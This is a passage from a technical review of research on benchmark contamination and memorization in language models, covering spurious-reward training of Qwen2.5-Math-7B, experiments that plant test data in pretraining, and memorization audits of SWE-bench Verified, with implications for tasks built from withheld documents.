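The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with Llama-3.1-8B for comparison.

| Test | Problems | Qwen, full problem: right answer | Qwen, first 60%: right answer | Qwen, first 60%: rest reproduced exactly | Llama, first 60%: rest reproduced exactly |
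|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 72.2% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 53.0% | 43.4% | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 14.7% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 7.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

This probe is a kind of withheld-document task. If a task builder had hidden the last 40% of each MATH-500 problem and rewarded exact reproduction, this model would have received full reward more than half the time before any training on the task.

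The two AIME rows are the most informative, because they show the same competition one year apart. When Qwen2.5 was released, the 2024 problems were public and the 2025 problems did not exist. On the 2024 problems, Qwen got four of 30 right whether it saw the whole problem or only the first 40%. On the 2025 problems, it got five right from the whole text, one from the first 80% and none from the first 60%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so four lucky guesses are very unlikely. Thirty problems is a small sample, but the same pattern appears on a larger scale in MATH-500 and in AMC, another American competition.

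MinervaMath is an exception. It has been public since 2022, yet Qwen reproduced the ending of only one of its 272 problems. The fact that a document was on the web before a model's knowledge cutoff is therefore weak evidence that the model can recite it. The number of copies may matter. Wu and colleagues point to code repositories that store benchmark problems beside their official solutions, and a popular test is likely to appear in many of them.

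Wu and colleagues report that, given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.4%. This comparison overstates the gap, because Llama solved only 1.6% of the complete problems under the same settings and so had almost no accuracy to lose. The instruction-tuned Llama is a fairer comparison. It solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones. Either some problems can be answered from their opening, perhaps because the rest only specifies the form of the answer, or Llama has seen a few of them too. Qwen kept about three quarters of its full-problem accuracy and the tuned Llama about a third, which is still a large gap but much smaller than 53.6% against 2.4%. Comparing how often the models complete the problem text exactly avoids this difficulty, since continuing a text is what an untuned model does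 best.

### How much of the gain came from the prompt

The starting score of 49.4% was itself misleading. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, meaning it was pretrained but not taught to hold conversations. Evaluators often wrap each problem in a chat template, fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Before any further training, Wu and colleagues measured the model's score on MATH-500 as 50.6% with Qwen's official template and 72.2% without it.

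Training with random rewards raised the model's score in Shao and colleagues' experiment from 49.4% to 70.8%, slightly below the score Wu and colleagues got by leaving out the template. Correct rewards raised it to 78.5%. The two groups' settings were not identical, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that adapting to the prompt could account for the whole gain from random rewards and about three quarters of the gain from correct ones. Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and found only marginal gains for the instruction-tuned Qwen, which had already been trained to use the template.

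Other changes to the prompt had similar effects. Shao and colleagues found that even lorem ipsum placeholder text could raise the untrained model's score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post from the same project, the best irrelevant prompt improved the score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt.

None of this rules out memory, because the template suppresses recall as well. When given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen answered 53.6% correctly without the template and 20.2% with it. Training that teaches the model to cope with the template would restore its remembered answers along with its ability to solve problems. Someone who checks a policy for memory using an unsuitable prompt can therefore miss most of it.

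### Arithmetic that nobody had written down

To separate memory from ability, Wu and colleagues needed problems that could not have been in the training data. They wrote a program that builds random arithmetic expressions from the integers 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The dataset, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems at each length from one to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step problems and 700 ten-step problems, and kept the other 300 of each for validation.

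The answers are often long decimals, which the model almost never matches exactly, so a right/wrong reward would nearly always be zero. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for getting close. For a model's answer a and a true answer b,

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. One of their five-step problems has the answer 8586.000365. A model that answers 8586 gets almost the full reward, and one that answers 8587 gets about 0.5.

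With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable. They brought small gains on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model learning the answer format, but the gains faded on ten-step problems. A reward that favoured wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

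Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains its gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500. They argue that if strength were the cause, random rewards should have improved its arithmetic too.

The experiment shows that random rewards are no general substitute for correct ones, but long arithmetic is a poor match for competition problems. A competition problem can be approached in several ways, so a model may improve by using its best method more often. An arithmetic expression leaves little choice of method, and the difficulty is in doing each step accurately. We would therefore also expect random rewards to fail here if they merely strengthen good habits.

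Before training, Qwen gave high probabilities to the digits of its final answers on MATH-500, but its probabilities on ten-step arithmetic were more spread out, often around 0.5. Clipping would therefore favour the MATH-500 answers. Wu and colleagues take the high probabilities as a sign of memory, but they are weak evidence for it, because a model that has just worked out a problem correctly will also give its final answer a probability near 1.

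New competition problems are a better control than arithmetic because they have the same format and are of the same kind as the older ones, and Shao and colleagues included some. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, the boxed, wrong-answer and random rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. The smaller gains from random and wrong-answer rewards on the 2025 problems fit contamination, but the two sets may also differ in difficulty, and with 30 problems each the estimates are noisy.

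### Memory or habit

Shao and colleagues proposed that spurious rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores partly by making it write code more often, rather than by drawing out stored answers. Before training with these rewards, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. The training raised the share with code to over 90%, and on average 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code. Without the training, making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the scores of Llama and OLMo models, which would explain why random rewards did not help them.

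Code does not explain all of the improvement, however. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any solution containing Python, rewarding boxed answers no longer improved performance, but rewarding wrong answers still helped as much as before on MATH-500. They suggest that rewarding wrong answers also encouraged other useful behavior, such as less repetition.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when the numbers in familiar benchmark problems changed, which is a strong point in favour of the habit explanation. Stored answers would be wrong for the new numbers, so the model must have had a method that worked on those problems. But the model stopped writing code when the problems were retold as a different story, so the method seems to depend on familiar wording.

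The two explanations probably overlap. In one of Shao and colleagues' samples, the model writes a short program to find the distance between two points, then supplies the program's output itself, correct to 14 decimal places. It seems more likely that the model had seen this number than that it had calculated it. Wu and colleagues also found valid Python in Qwen's answers to truncated problems. Both groups suspect that the pretraining data included worked solutions, and Shao and colleagues think many of these contained code. Such documents could have given the model the answers to some problems and a method for solving many others.

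The completion test shows that Qwen memorized much of MATH-500's problems, but not that the gain from random rewards comes from recalling them. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues kept code as their main example but stated that gains from random rewards can occur without real improvements in capability.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the clipping explanation and the idea that the effect is limited to Qwen. They derive a limit on how much clipping can contribute under random rewards and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes a model's outputs more uniform, which may or may not make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which they say contamination alone cannot explain. QwQ comes from the developers of Qwen and may share its contamination,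 so the Llama result matters more. It conflicts with the findings of Shao and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards do not reliably help and sometimes do harm. The effect evidently depends on the details of training, and its cause is still disputed.

A useless reward can produce an impressive result, which matters more to anyone designing a withheld-document task than the dispute does. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running spurious rewards as a control. The equivalent control here would be to grade each answer against an unrelated document. If the policy's benchmark scores rise about as much as they do with the real documents, its reasoning about those documents did not cause the improvement.

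### Looking for the memory inside the network

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with spurious rewards. As the model was trained with rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, including the problem, so it was predicting the answers better and the surrounding text worse. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

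Qwen2.5-Math-7B processes text in 28 successive layers. To find which layers were responsible for the improved accuracy, Yan and colleagues copied the trained model's internal activity into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the improvement this reproduced. It reproduced much of the improvement through layer 20, but far less at layer 21. Based on this and several other measurements, they propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorized answer and that later layers adapt to the signal.

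They then restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Accuracy on the MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%. It hardly changed on questions the model had solved both before and after training, and it stayed at 70% on the comparable LiveMathBench questions.

Yan and colleagues count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, so they also count questions on which the model improved for other reasons. In this experiment, the original model scored 78% on the "leaked" MATH-500 questions, even though it had by definition got them all wrong earlier. It could probably already answer many of them on a good attempt. Training raised the score by 20 points from that 78%, and restoring the layers removed 12 of those points.

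The MinervaMath results give a further reason to doubt that these layers only retrieve memorized answers. Yan and colleagues treat the benchmark as contaminated, and restoring the same layers lowered accuracy on its leaked questions from 88% to 72%. But Wu and colleagues had found almost no verbatim memory of that set. Yan and colleagues report that training improved the model's ability to complete the MinervaMath questions that went from wrong to right, so the model may have already stored some of them in a form that was hard to retrieve. If it had not, these layers must contribute to improvements unrelated to memorized answers.

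A more selective test used a detector that measures activity in layer 19. Yan and colleagues set its threshold so that it would rarely flag control prompts, and they halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer whenever it flagged a prompt. The detector flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, but none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 LiveMathBench problems. It may be detecting the style of MATH-500 as well as the model's memory of it.

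The intervention made only 19 of the 128 improved answers wrong again, so about 15% of them depended on this pathway. The other 109 may rely on memories that the network can reach by other routes, or on better formatting and habits. The study is fairly persuasive evidence that spurious training can activate stored answers, but it does not show that most of the gain came from them.

### Published gains, measured again

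Scores can also be too high for reasons unrelated to memory. Wu, Tu and colleagues (2025) re-tested several published models in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using the same grader and matched settings and averaging 32 attempts at each problem. On AIME 2024, the small model Open-RS3 scored 30.9%, down from a reported 46.7%, and STILL-3 scored 31.5%, down from 39.3%. Other scores hardly changed. AceReason-Nemotron-14B fell from 78.6% to 77.3%, and DAPO-Qwen-32B rose from 50.0% to 51.6%.

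Both the original and the repeated tests used AIME 2024, so contamination cannot explain these differences. They come from different prompts, numbers of attempts and scoring rules, and from chance. Each problem on a 30-problem test is worth 3.3 points, and Wu, Tu and colleagues estimate that random variation and sampling settings alone can shift a score by three to five points. Their table compares reported and repeated scores for the same trained models, without comparing them to the untrained versions, so it does not show how much of the gain from training is real. Still, this much variation makes small improvements on such tests hard to interpret, including the 0.73-point gain on AIME 2025 that Wang and colleagues reported for filling in missing formulas.

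Wu, Tu and colleagues also repeated the partial-prompt test and added a control to check whether Qwen completes mathematics problems well just because it is good at finishing questions of any kind. They cut off the last 20% of each trivia question in SimpleQA. Qwen2.5-32B reproduced 23.1% of the endings exactly, a Llama model 19.9% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B only 12.5%. So Qwen is not unusually good at completing questions in general. Mathematics problems have more predictable wording than trivia, but Qwen's failure on AIME 2025 suggests that predictable wording is not enough to explain its success on other mathematics problems either.

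### The same test on Qwen3

Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, so what they memorized is weak evidence of what a newer model has memorized. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3, released in 2025. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the base models reproduced the rest exactly in 21.8% of cases at 4 billion parameters, 32.0% at 8 billion and 43.6% at 14 billion. None completed any AIME 2025 problem. Yan and colleagues found signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B too, but spurious rewards activated memorization less strongly in it than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

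The post-trained version of the 14-billion-parameter model, which Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions and reason, reproduced only 7.4% of the endings but still answered 24.8% of the truncated problems correctly. It may have guessed some of those answers from the opening, as Llama seems to have done. But the drop from 43.6% to 7.4% more likely reflects a change in how the model responds to an unfinished question than a loss of what it learned in pretraining. A policy that cannot reproduce a document may therefore still have memorized the part that earns the reward.

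## Experiments that plant test answers in pretraining

Audits like those of Qwen2.5 can show that a model has memorized a test, but not how much this raised its score, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. Researchers can measure the effect by inserting known texts into the training data and comparing the model's results on those texts with its results on similar texts they left out, or with the results of a model trained without the insertions. Most of these experiments measure test scores and stop when pretraining ends, but Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, also trained their models with GRPO afterward.

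### How many copies it takes

*Hubble* (2025) describes a family of models that Wei, Godbole and colleagues built to study memorization. They collected book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts, and randomly assigned each one to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data. Together, the copies made up only 0.08% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or 0.016% of a 500-billion-token one. Because the assignment was random, differences in how well a model knows the texts can be attributed to how often they appeared.

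Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. With the same number of copies, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus memorized less than one trained on the smaller corpus on nearly every measure. Larger models also needed fewer copies than smaller ones to memorize a text. With the smaller corpus, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the tests.

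*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) had already found this kind of dilution with multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of questions its models answered correctly. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount the "Chinchilla" rule recommends for using a fixed computing budget efficiently.

| Parameters | Questions left out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
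|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Planting four copies of the test answers raised the smallest model's score by about 6 points and the largest model's by 16. But most recent models train on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. When Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model on twice the recommended amount, 12 copies raised its score by 18 points. At 15 times the recommended amount, 12 copies made no measurable difference.

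A model can answer a multiple-choice question with little memorization, since it only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. A withheld-document task requires it to generate text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied generated answers using the MATH test set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They pretrained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the test set. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to near the maximum.

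The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest model's. Both shares are much larger than any ordinary document's share of a real corpus.

A single copy left no trace in the scores, but it made the models better at predicting the reference solutions. In almost every model, the prediction error fell below the limit that Schaeffer and colleagues' fitted curve gives for training on clean data with unlimited computing power. That limit is an extrapolation from five very small models, so the comparison deserves little weight. Still, the improved prediction shows that memorization can be measurable in a model's probabilities even when it does not show in its answers.

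Random sampling also easily disrupted the recall of long memorized solutions. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable token, and at zero it never does. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. A single wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorized text. Reinforcement learning needs a temperature above zero, because otherwise all the answers in a group would be the same. Verbatim recall of a long passage is therefore probably a smaller threat to the reward than recall of a short formula or the gist.

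### Early copies fade

Bordt and colleagues also trained a 124-million-parameter model on 15 times the Chinchilla amount of text, inserting all copies of the test questions between the first and second multiples. After one more multiple, the model was still more accurate on the planted questions, regardless of how many copies had been inserted. After five more, even questions with 144 copies had lost their advantage.

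A larger model also forgot the test answers. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, and trained it on benchmark questions four times. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then resumed normal training for 13% of the remaining training time, and 87% of the gain disappeared, leaving about 2 points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the small-model experiment inside a bigger training run and also found significant forgetting.

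Wei and colleagues saw the same effect with other kinds of text. They trained six models with 1 billion parameters, and the planted texts appeared in only one half or one quarter of each model's training. If all the copies appeared in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. If they appeared in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model trained with the copies spread throughout.

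Models forget partly because of weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each step and so gradually reduces the effect of early updates. Bordt and colleagues found that models forget even faster than this shrinkage implies. From published training settings, they infer that Llama 3 405B has forgotten the data from the start of its training.

A document that a model read once, early in a long run, may therefore not improve its answers. This helps people who build tasks from obscure papers, but they seldom know when the model read them. Developers often end pretraining with a stage of carefully selected text, which could easily include such a paper. Famous novels are different because excerpts and summaries of them recur throughout the data. Bordt and colleagues found that models remembered questions spread throughout training better than questions concentrated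 at the end. Wei and colleagues found the reverse, but in both studies the models remembered repeated texts.

### Later training can bring them back

In these experiments, a text counts as forgotten when the model no longer does better on it. Kocyigit and Yildirim tested whether the model had actually forgotten such texts.

The researchers started from four existing models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion, and continued pretraining each on 25 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. They trained two versions of each model, one on clean data and one with five copies of two test sets scattered through the first 2 billion tokens. The test sets were GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and MBPP, which contains short Python exercises. The remaining tokens, more than 23 billion, contained no planted questions.

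The contaminated models' scores jumped when the test questions appeared in their training data, then fell again. By the end of pretraining, the two versions did not differ consistently. Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave both versions one of two kinds of further training on the tests' official training questions, which do not include the test questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions. In GRPO, it wrote 16 answers to each problem and, for mathematics, received 2 points for a correct answer, plus fewer points for formatting.

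Both fine-tuning and GRPO reopened the gap. The contaminated version led by more than 2 percentage points for every reported model, in both mathematics and code, with one exception, the smallest Qwen's GSM8K score after fine-tuning. The same Qwen had the widest gap, about 4 points, after GRPO. In the other models, fine-tuning opened a wider gap than GRPO did.

These gaps are small compared with their uncertainty. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so Kocyigit and Yildirim's formula gives a 95% margin of error of 3 to 4 points on a single gap. For MBPP, with 500 problems, the margin is about 6 points. The formula probably overstates the margin by treating the two scores as independent, since both versions answer the same questions. But it also leaves out variation between training runs, which understates the margin. The case for resurfacing therefore depends on the gaps pointing the same way in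 nearly every comparison.

The "clean" versions may also have been partly contaminated. Qwen2.5 had memorized much of MATH-500 before the experiment, and it may have seen GSM8K as well. Since both versions start from the same model, the gap between them still measures the effect of five extra copies, but it could understate the effect of a first exposure.

If the result holds up, a low score before reinforcement learning does not prove that a policy has never seen a document. Yang and colleagues' trivia experiments support this conclusion, since training led a model to produce facts it had almost never produced before. Both experiments rewarded answers to questions other than the ones used to measure recall. A withheld-document task rewards reproducing the remembered document itself, so it could increase recall more, but neither experiment tested this.

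### Fine-tuning after a heavy dose

Schaeffer and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on official training problems, and the effect depended on how many copies of the MATH test set a model had seen. With fewer than 10 copies, fine-tuning improved the model's predictions of the test solutions. At 10 copies it made no difference, and above 10 it made the predictions worse.

When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the numbers in the test problems, fine-tuning improved the predictions in 14 of 17 conditions, so the heavily contaminated models were not getting worse at mathematics in general. Their explanation is that the models learned something about solving problems while losing some of the solutions they had memorized. In the heavily contaminated models, the loss was larger than the gain.

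This conflicts less with Kocyigit and Yildirim's result than it appears to. Schaeffer and colleagues compare a contaminated model with itself before fine-tuning, whereas Kocyigit and Yildirim compare it with a clean model that had the same fine-tuning. A contaminated model could lose some of its memorized solutions and still outperform the clean one. Kocyigit and Yildirim's dose, five copies in 25 billion tokens, is also a tiny fraction of what Schaeffer and colleagues' small models received. Fine-tuning on fresh problems doesn't dependably clean a policy, because it may do the opposite at the low doses most documents have.

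### Whether leaked answers teach a general skill

Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested both versions on two benchmarks they had not planted, GSMPlus for mathematics and HumanEval for code. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated version scored higher only on the leaked tests. Familiarity with the wording of the test prompt is unlikely to explain this, since it would have helped on GSMPlus too. After GRPO, the contaminated version also scored higher on the unplanted tests, but by a smaller margin. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that the model learned something more general from the leaked material during GRPO, perhaps because worked test problems are better training data than most web text, and perhaps because the planted copies used the same prompt as the tests.

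GSMPlus is weak evidence of a general gain, however, because its problems are altered versions of GSM8K problems, and remembering the original solution could help with the altered one. HumanEval is better evidence because it has no such connection to MBPP, although Kocyigit and Yildirim caution that the two differ in difficulty.

They also looked at how the pattern changes with size, by subtracting the contaminated model's lead on GSMPlus from its lead on GSM8K:

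d = (lead on GSM8K) − (lead on GSMPlus)

A large d means the leak helped mainly on the leaked test. After fine-tuning, d was larger in the bigger models. After GRPO it was smaller, and in some cases negative. Each family had only two model sizes, none above 4 billion parameters, so these results are only weak evidence of a trend.

Other experiments found no such general benefit. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, even heavily contaminated models solved almost none of them. But the clean models had solved at most 2 problems in 5,000 (0.04%). Models that weak have little skill for a leaked solution to improve, and none of them was trained with reinforcement learning.

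Wei and colleagues also planted sentences from WinoGrande, a test made up of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. When they planted one sentence from a pair, the models answered its partner less accurately than sentences from pairs that weren't in their training data, presumably because the models repeated the memorized answer.

If a policy trained on withheld documents gets better at new tasks, the improvement may be genuine even if leaked documents contributed to it. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the training set was clean. For the same reason, finding a few leaked documents in a training set doesn't justify assuming that the training was worthless.

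### Exact copies and retellings

Nearly all of these experiments plant exact copies of the texts they later test. A real policy may know a novel mainly from retellings.

Wei and colleagues made a start on this by having another model rewrite some of the texts so that every copy was different. The biographies described invented people, with details such as birthplace, university and occupation. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model picked out these details more accurately after many rewritten copies than after the same number of exact ones. The variety seems to have helped it learn the facts and not just the sentences. But rewritten questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not help the models answer the originals, and accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. This may be because the models could barely do the exam anyway. Even the clean 8-billion-parameter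 model trained on the same amount of text scored 28%, where guessing gives 25%.

Plans need only the gist, so the biography experiments are probably the better guide for them. If so, experiments with exact copies may underestimate how much a policy remembers of a widely discussed book.

### Planting the documents behind a task

The experiment in *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real withheld-document task. The researchers extracted 351,000 sets of instructions from web pages. The model receives a goal, a list of materials and the number of steps, and has to write the steps. A grader with 8 billion parameters compares its answer with the original and fails it if any error would prevent someone from reaching the goal. In one task, selling a share in a jointly owned apartment, a model failed because it left out the original's 30-day wait for the co-owners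 to respond.

Using this grader for GRPO raised the share of successful answers by 10 to 13 percentage points in three models, for example from 38.5% to 48.6% in Qwen3-8B. Pretraining data usually includes web pages, so Chang and colleagues tested how much memory of the source pages could help. They trained two Olmo 3 models that had finished the main part of pretraining on 10 billion more tokens, in which different groups of source pages appeared 0, 1, 3, 6 or 10 times.

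| Times the page appeared | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters: perplexity of the page | 10.4 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion parameters: successful answers | 14.0% | 17.3% | 15.8% | 15.7% | 16.5% |
| 32 billion parameters: perplexity of the page | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 32 billion parameters: successful answers | 33.3% | 39.3% | 39.4% | 38.1% | 37.9% |

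After the pages had appeared ten times, the models could predict them almost word for word, but they did no better on the tasks than after one appearance. Memorizing a page evidently did not enable them to use it when a question took a different form. Wei and colleagues found something similar when they planted test questions in one format and asked them in another.

The gains of 3.3 and 6.0 points from zero appearances to one are harder to interpret. Each group has 2,700 tasks, so the gains are too large to be sampling error. But the groups contain different pages, and the pages that never appeared may have produced harder tasks. That would also explain why more appearances brought no further gain.

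Chang and colleagues conclude that memorizing the sources cannot account for the gains from GRPO. This is reasonable for instructions, which a model can often work out from general knowledge, but the conclusion rests on scores measured before any reinforcement learning. At that stage, Kocyigit and Yildirim's contaminated models also looked nearly the same as the clean ones. A more direct test would be to run GRPO on tasks from pages that were planted in pretraining and pages that were not, and compare how fast the reward rises.

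## Evidence from code benchmarks and repository tasks

A software project keeps its files in a repository, along with a record of every change. Open-source projects publish theirs, mostly on GitHub, together with users' bug reports and the discussion of each fix. To make a task from a fix, a builder gives the model the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and withholds the fix itself. The builder can then grade the model's answer with the project's own tests. But pretraining data usually include a lot of public code, including the fix, which appears in the project's history, in every later copy of the code and sometimes in release notes. Researchers have mostly treated this as a problem for evaluation, so the experiments this section describes before SWE-RL measure recall or test scores, not the effects of training.

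### From bug report to hidden patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known collection of such tasks. It has 2,294 of them from 12 Python projects. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 850 from Django, a framework for building websites, and 386 from SymPy, a library for algebra, which together make up more than half of the total. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and published 500 of the sounder ones as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test for new models.

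OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a compact example. The bug report says that Django's `authenticate` function, which checks a name and password at login, shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The model receives this report and Django's code from before the fix. The hidden patch, meaning the list of lines that the developers changed, adds two lines to the file `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`:

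`if username is None or password is None:`
`    return`

Their position matters because some websites identify users by something else, such as an email address, and the function can conclude that the username is missing only after looking for that.

The model's patch must pass two sets of tests, which are also hidden. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Here, such a test could call the function without a username and count the database queries. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the real fix, so they catch patches that break something else.

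OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the task's number and part of the report's title, and asked it to recall the fix. The model named the right file and function and wrote the two lines word for word. OpenAI calls this the exact patch, but the model put the lines at the top of the function, before the search for an email address. The login would therefore fail if a website's code passed the address to the function as an email rather than a username. The patch would fail a test covering that case, but would get a high score from a grader that compared only the text.

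### Naming the faulty file from the report alone

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a bug report and the project's name, but no code or list of files, and asked each model to name one file that the real fix changed. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but accuracy was at most 53% on tasks from popular projects outside the benchmark.

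Some reports mention the file, so Liang and colleagues also scored the models on reports without file paths or import statements. The table gives those results and an average calculated from their figures for the ten models. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which a model saw the faulty file with some functions removed and had to write them. The column gives the share of five-token sequences in Claude 4 Opus's version that also occur in the real, corrected code.

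| Source of the bug reports | File named correctly, average | File named correctly, o3 | Overlap with the real code, Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 59% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 57% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer reports, same projects | 39% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular Python projects | 37% | 47% | 13.9% |

The large drop is between older and newer bug reports from the same projects, and the further drop for different projects is small. Knowing a project well should help as much with its newer bugs as with its older ones, so this is good evidence that the models remember particular bugs or fixes. Liang and colleagues also argue that the models know the famous 500 tasks better than the rest of SWE-bench, but the results are less convincing evidence for that because the first two rows are so close in file naming.

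The newer bugs may be harder to locate, since a mature project has probably fixed many of its obvious ones. Most of the reports date from after SWE-bench's collection, but not necessarily from after every model's knowledge cutoff. If some models were trained on them, the table understates the effect of memorization.

In a third experiment, the models received only the lines just before each change and continued from there. o3-mini had the lowest rate, reproducing at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Claude 4 Opus had the highest, at 31.6%. Some of these passages may be short and predictable, and Liang and colleagues report no comparable figures for newer bugs, so 31.6% can't be taken as the share of tasks that Claude had memorized.

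Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, report an even wider gap. Given only the bug report, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every file that the fix changed in 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but in only 12% of tasks from five other popular projects. A fairer comparison counts the tasks where it named at least one correct file. By that measure, it scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified, 43% on the other projects and about 35% on two sets of bug reports from 2025. The gap between SWE-bench Verified and the other projects is smaller by this measure, presumably because fixes in those projects more often change several files.

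Familiarity with a project's layout probably explains part of what remains. Given a list of file names, Claude found at least one correct file in 87% of the tasks from January 2025, slightly more than the 84% on SWE-bench Verified. It still did worse on the other two comparison sets.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark

In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

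At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the original code that a correct solution need not share, and in 18.8% they checked for behavior missing from the description. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a programmer who fixes the bug but gives the function a different name fails the tests.

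OpenAI then tested for memorization by giving GPT-5 each task's description, real patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to get details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One judge model rated how much new information each model revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced the real patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. In the most striking example, the prompt identified the task only by its number, and Gemini named the file and reproduced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

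These are selected examples, and OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks on which each model showed strong recall. The audit therefore shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

The two problems make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A solver that reasons from the description will nearly always fail such a task, while one that remembers the project's later history can pass. If the task were used in training, the difference between the success rates of recall and reasoning, a − b, would be close to its maximum.

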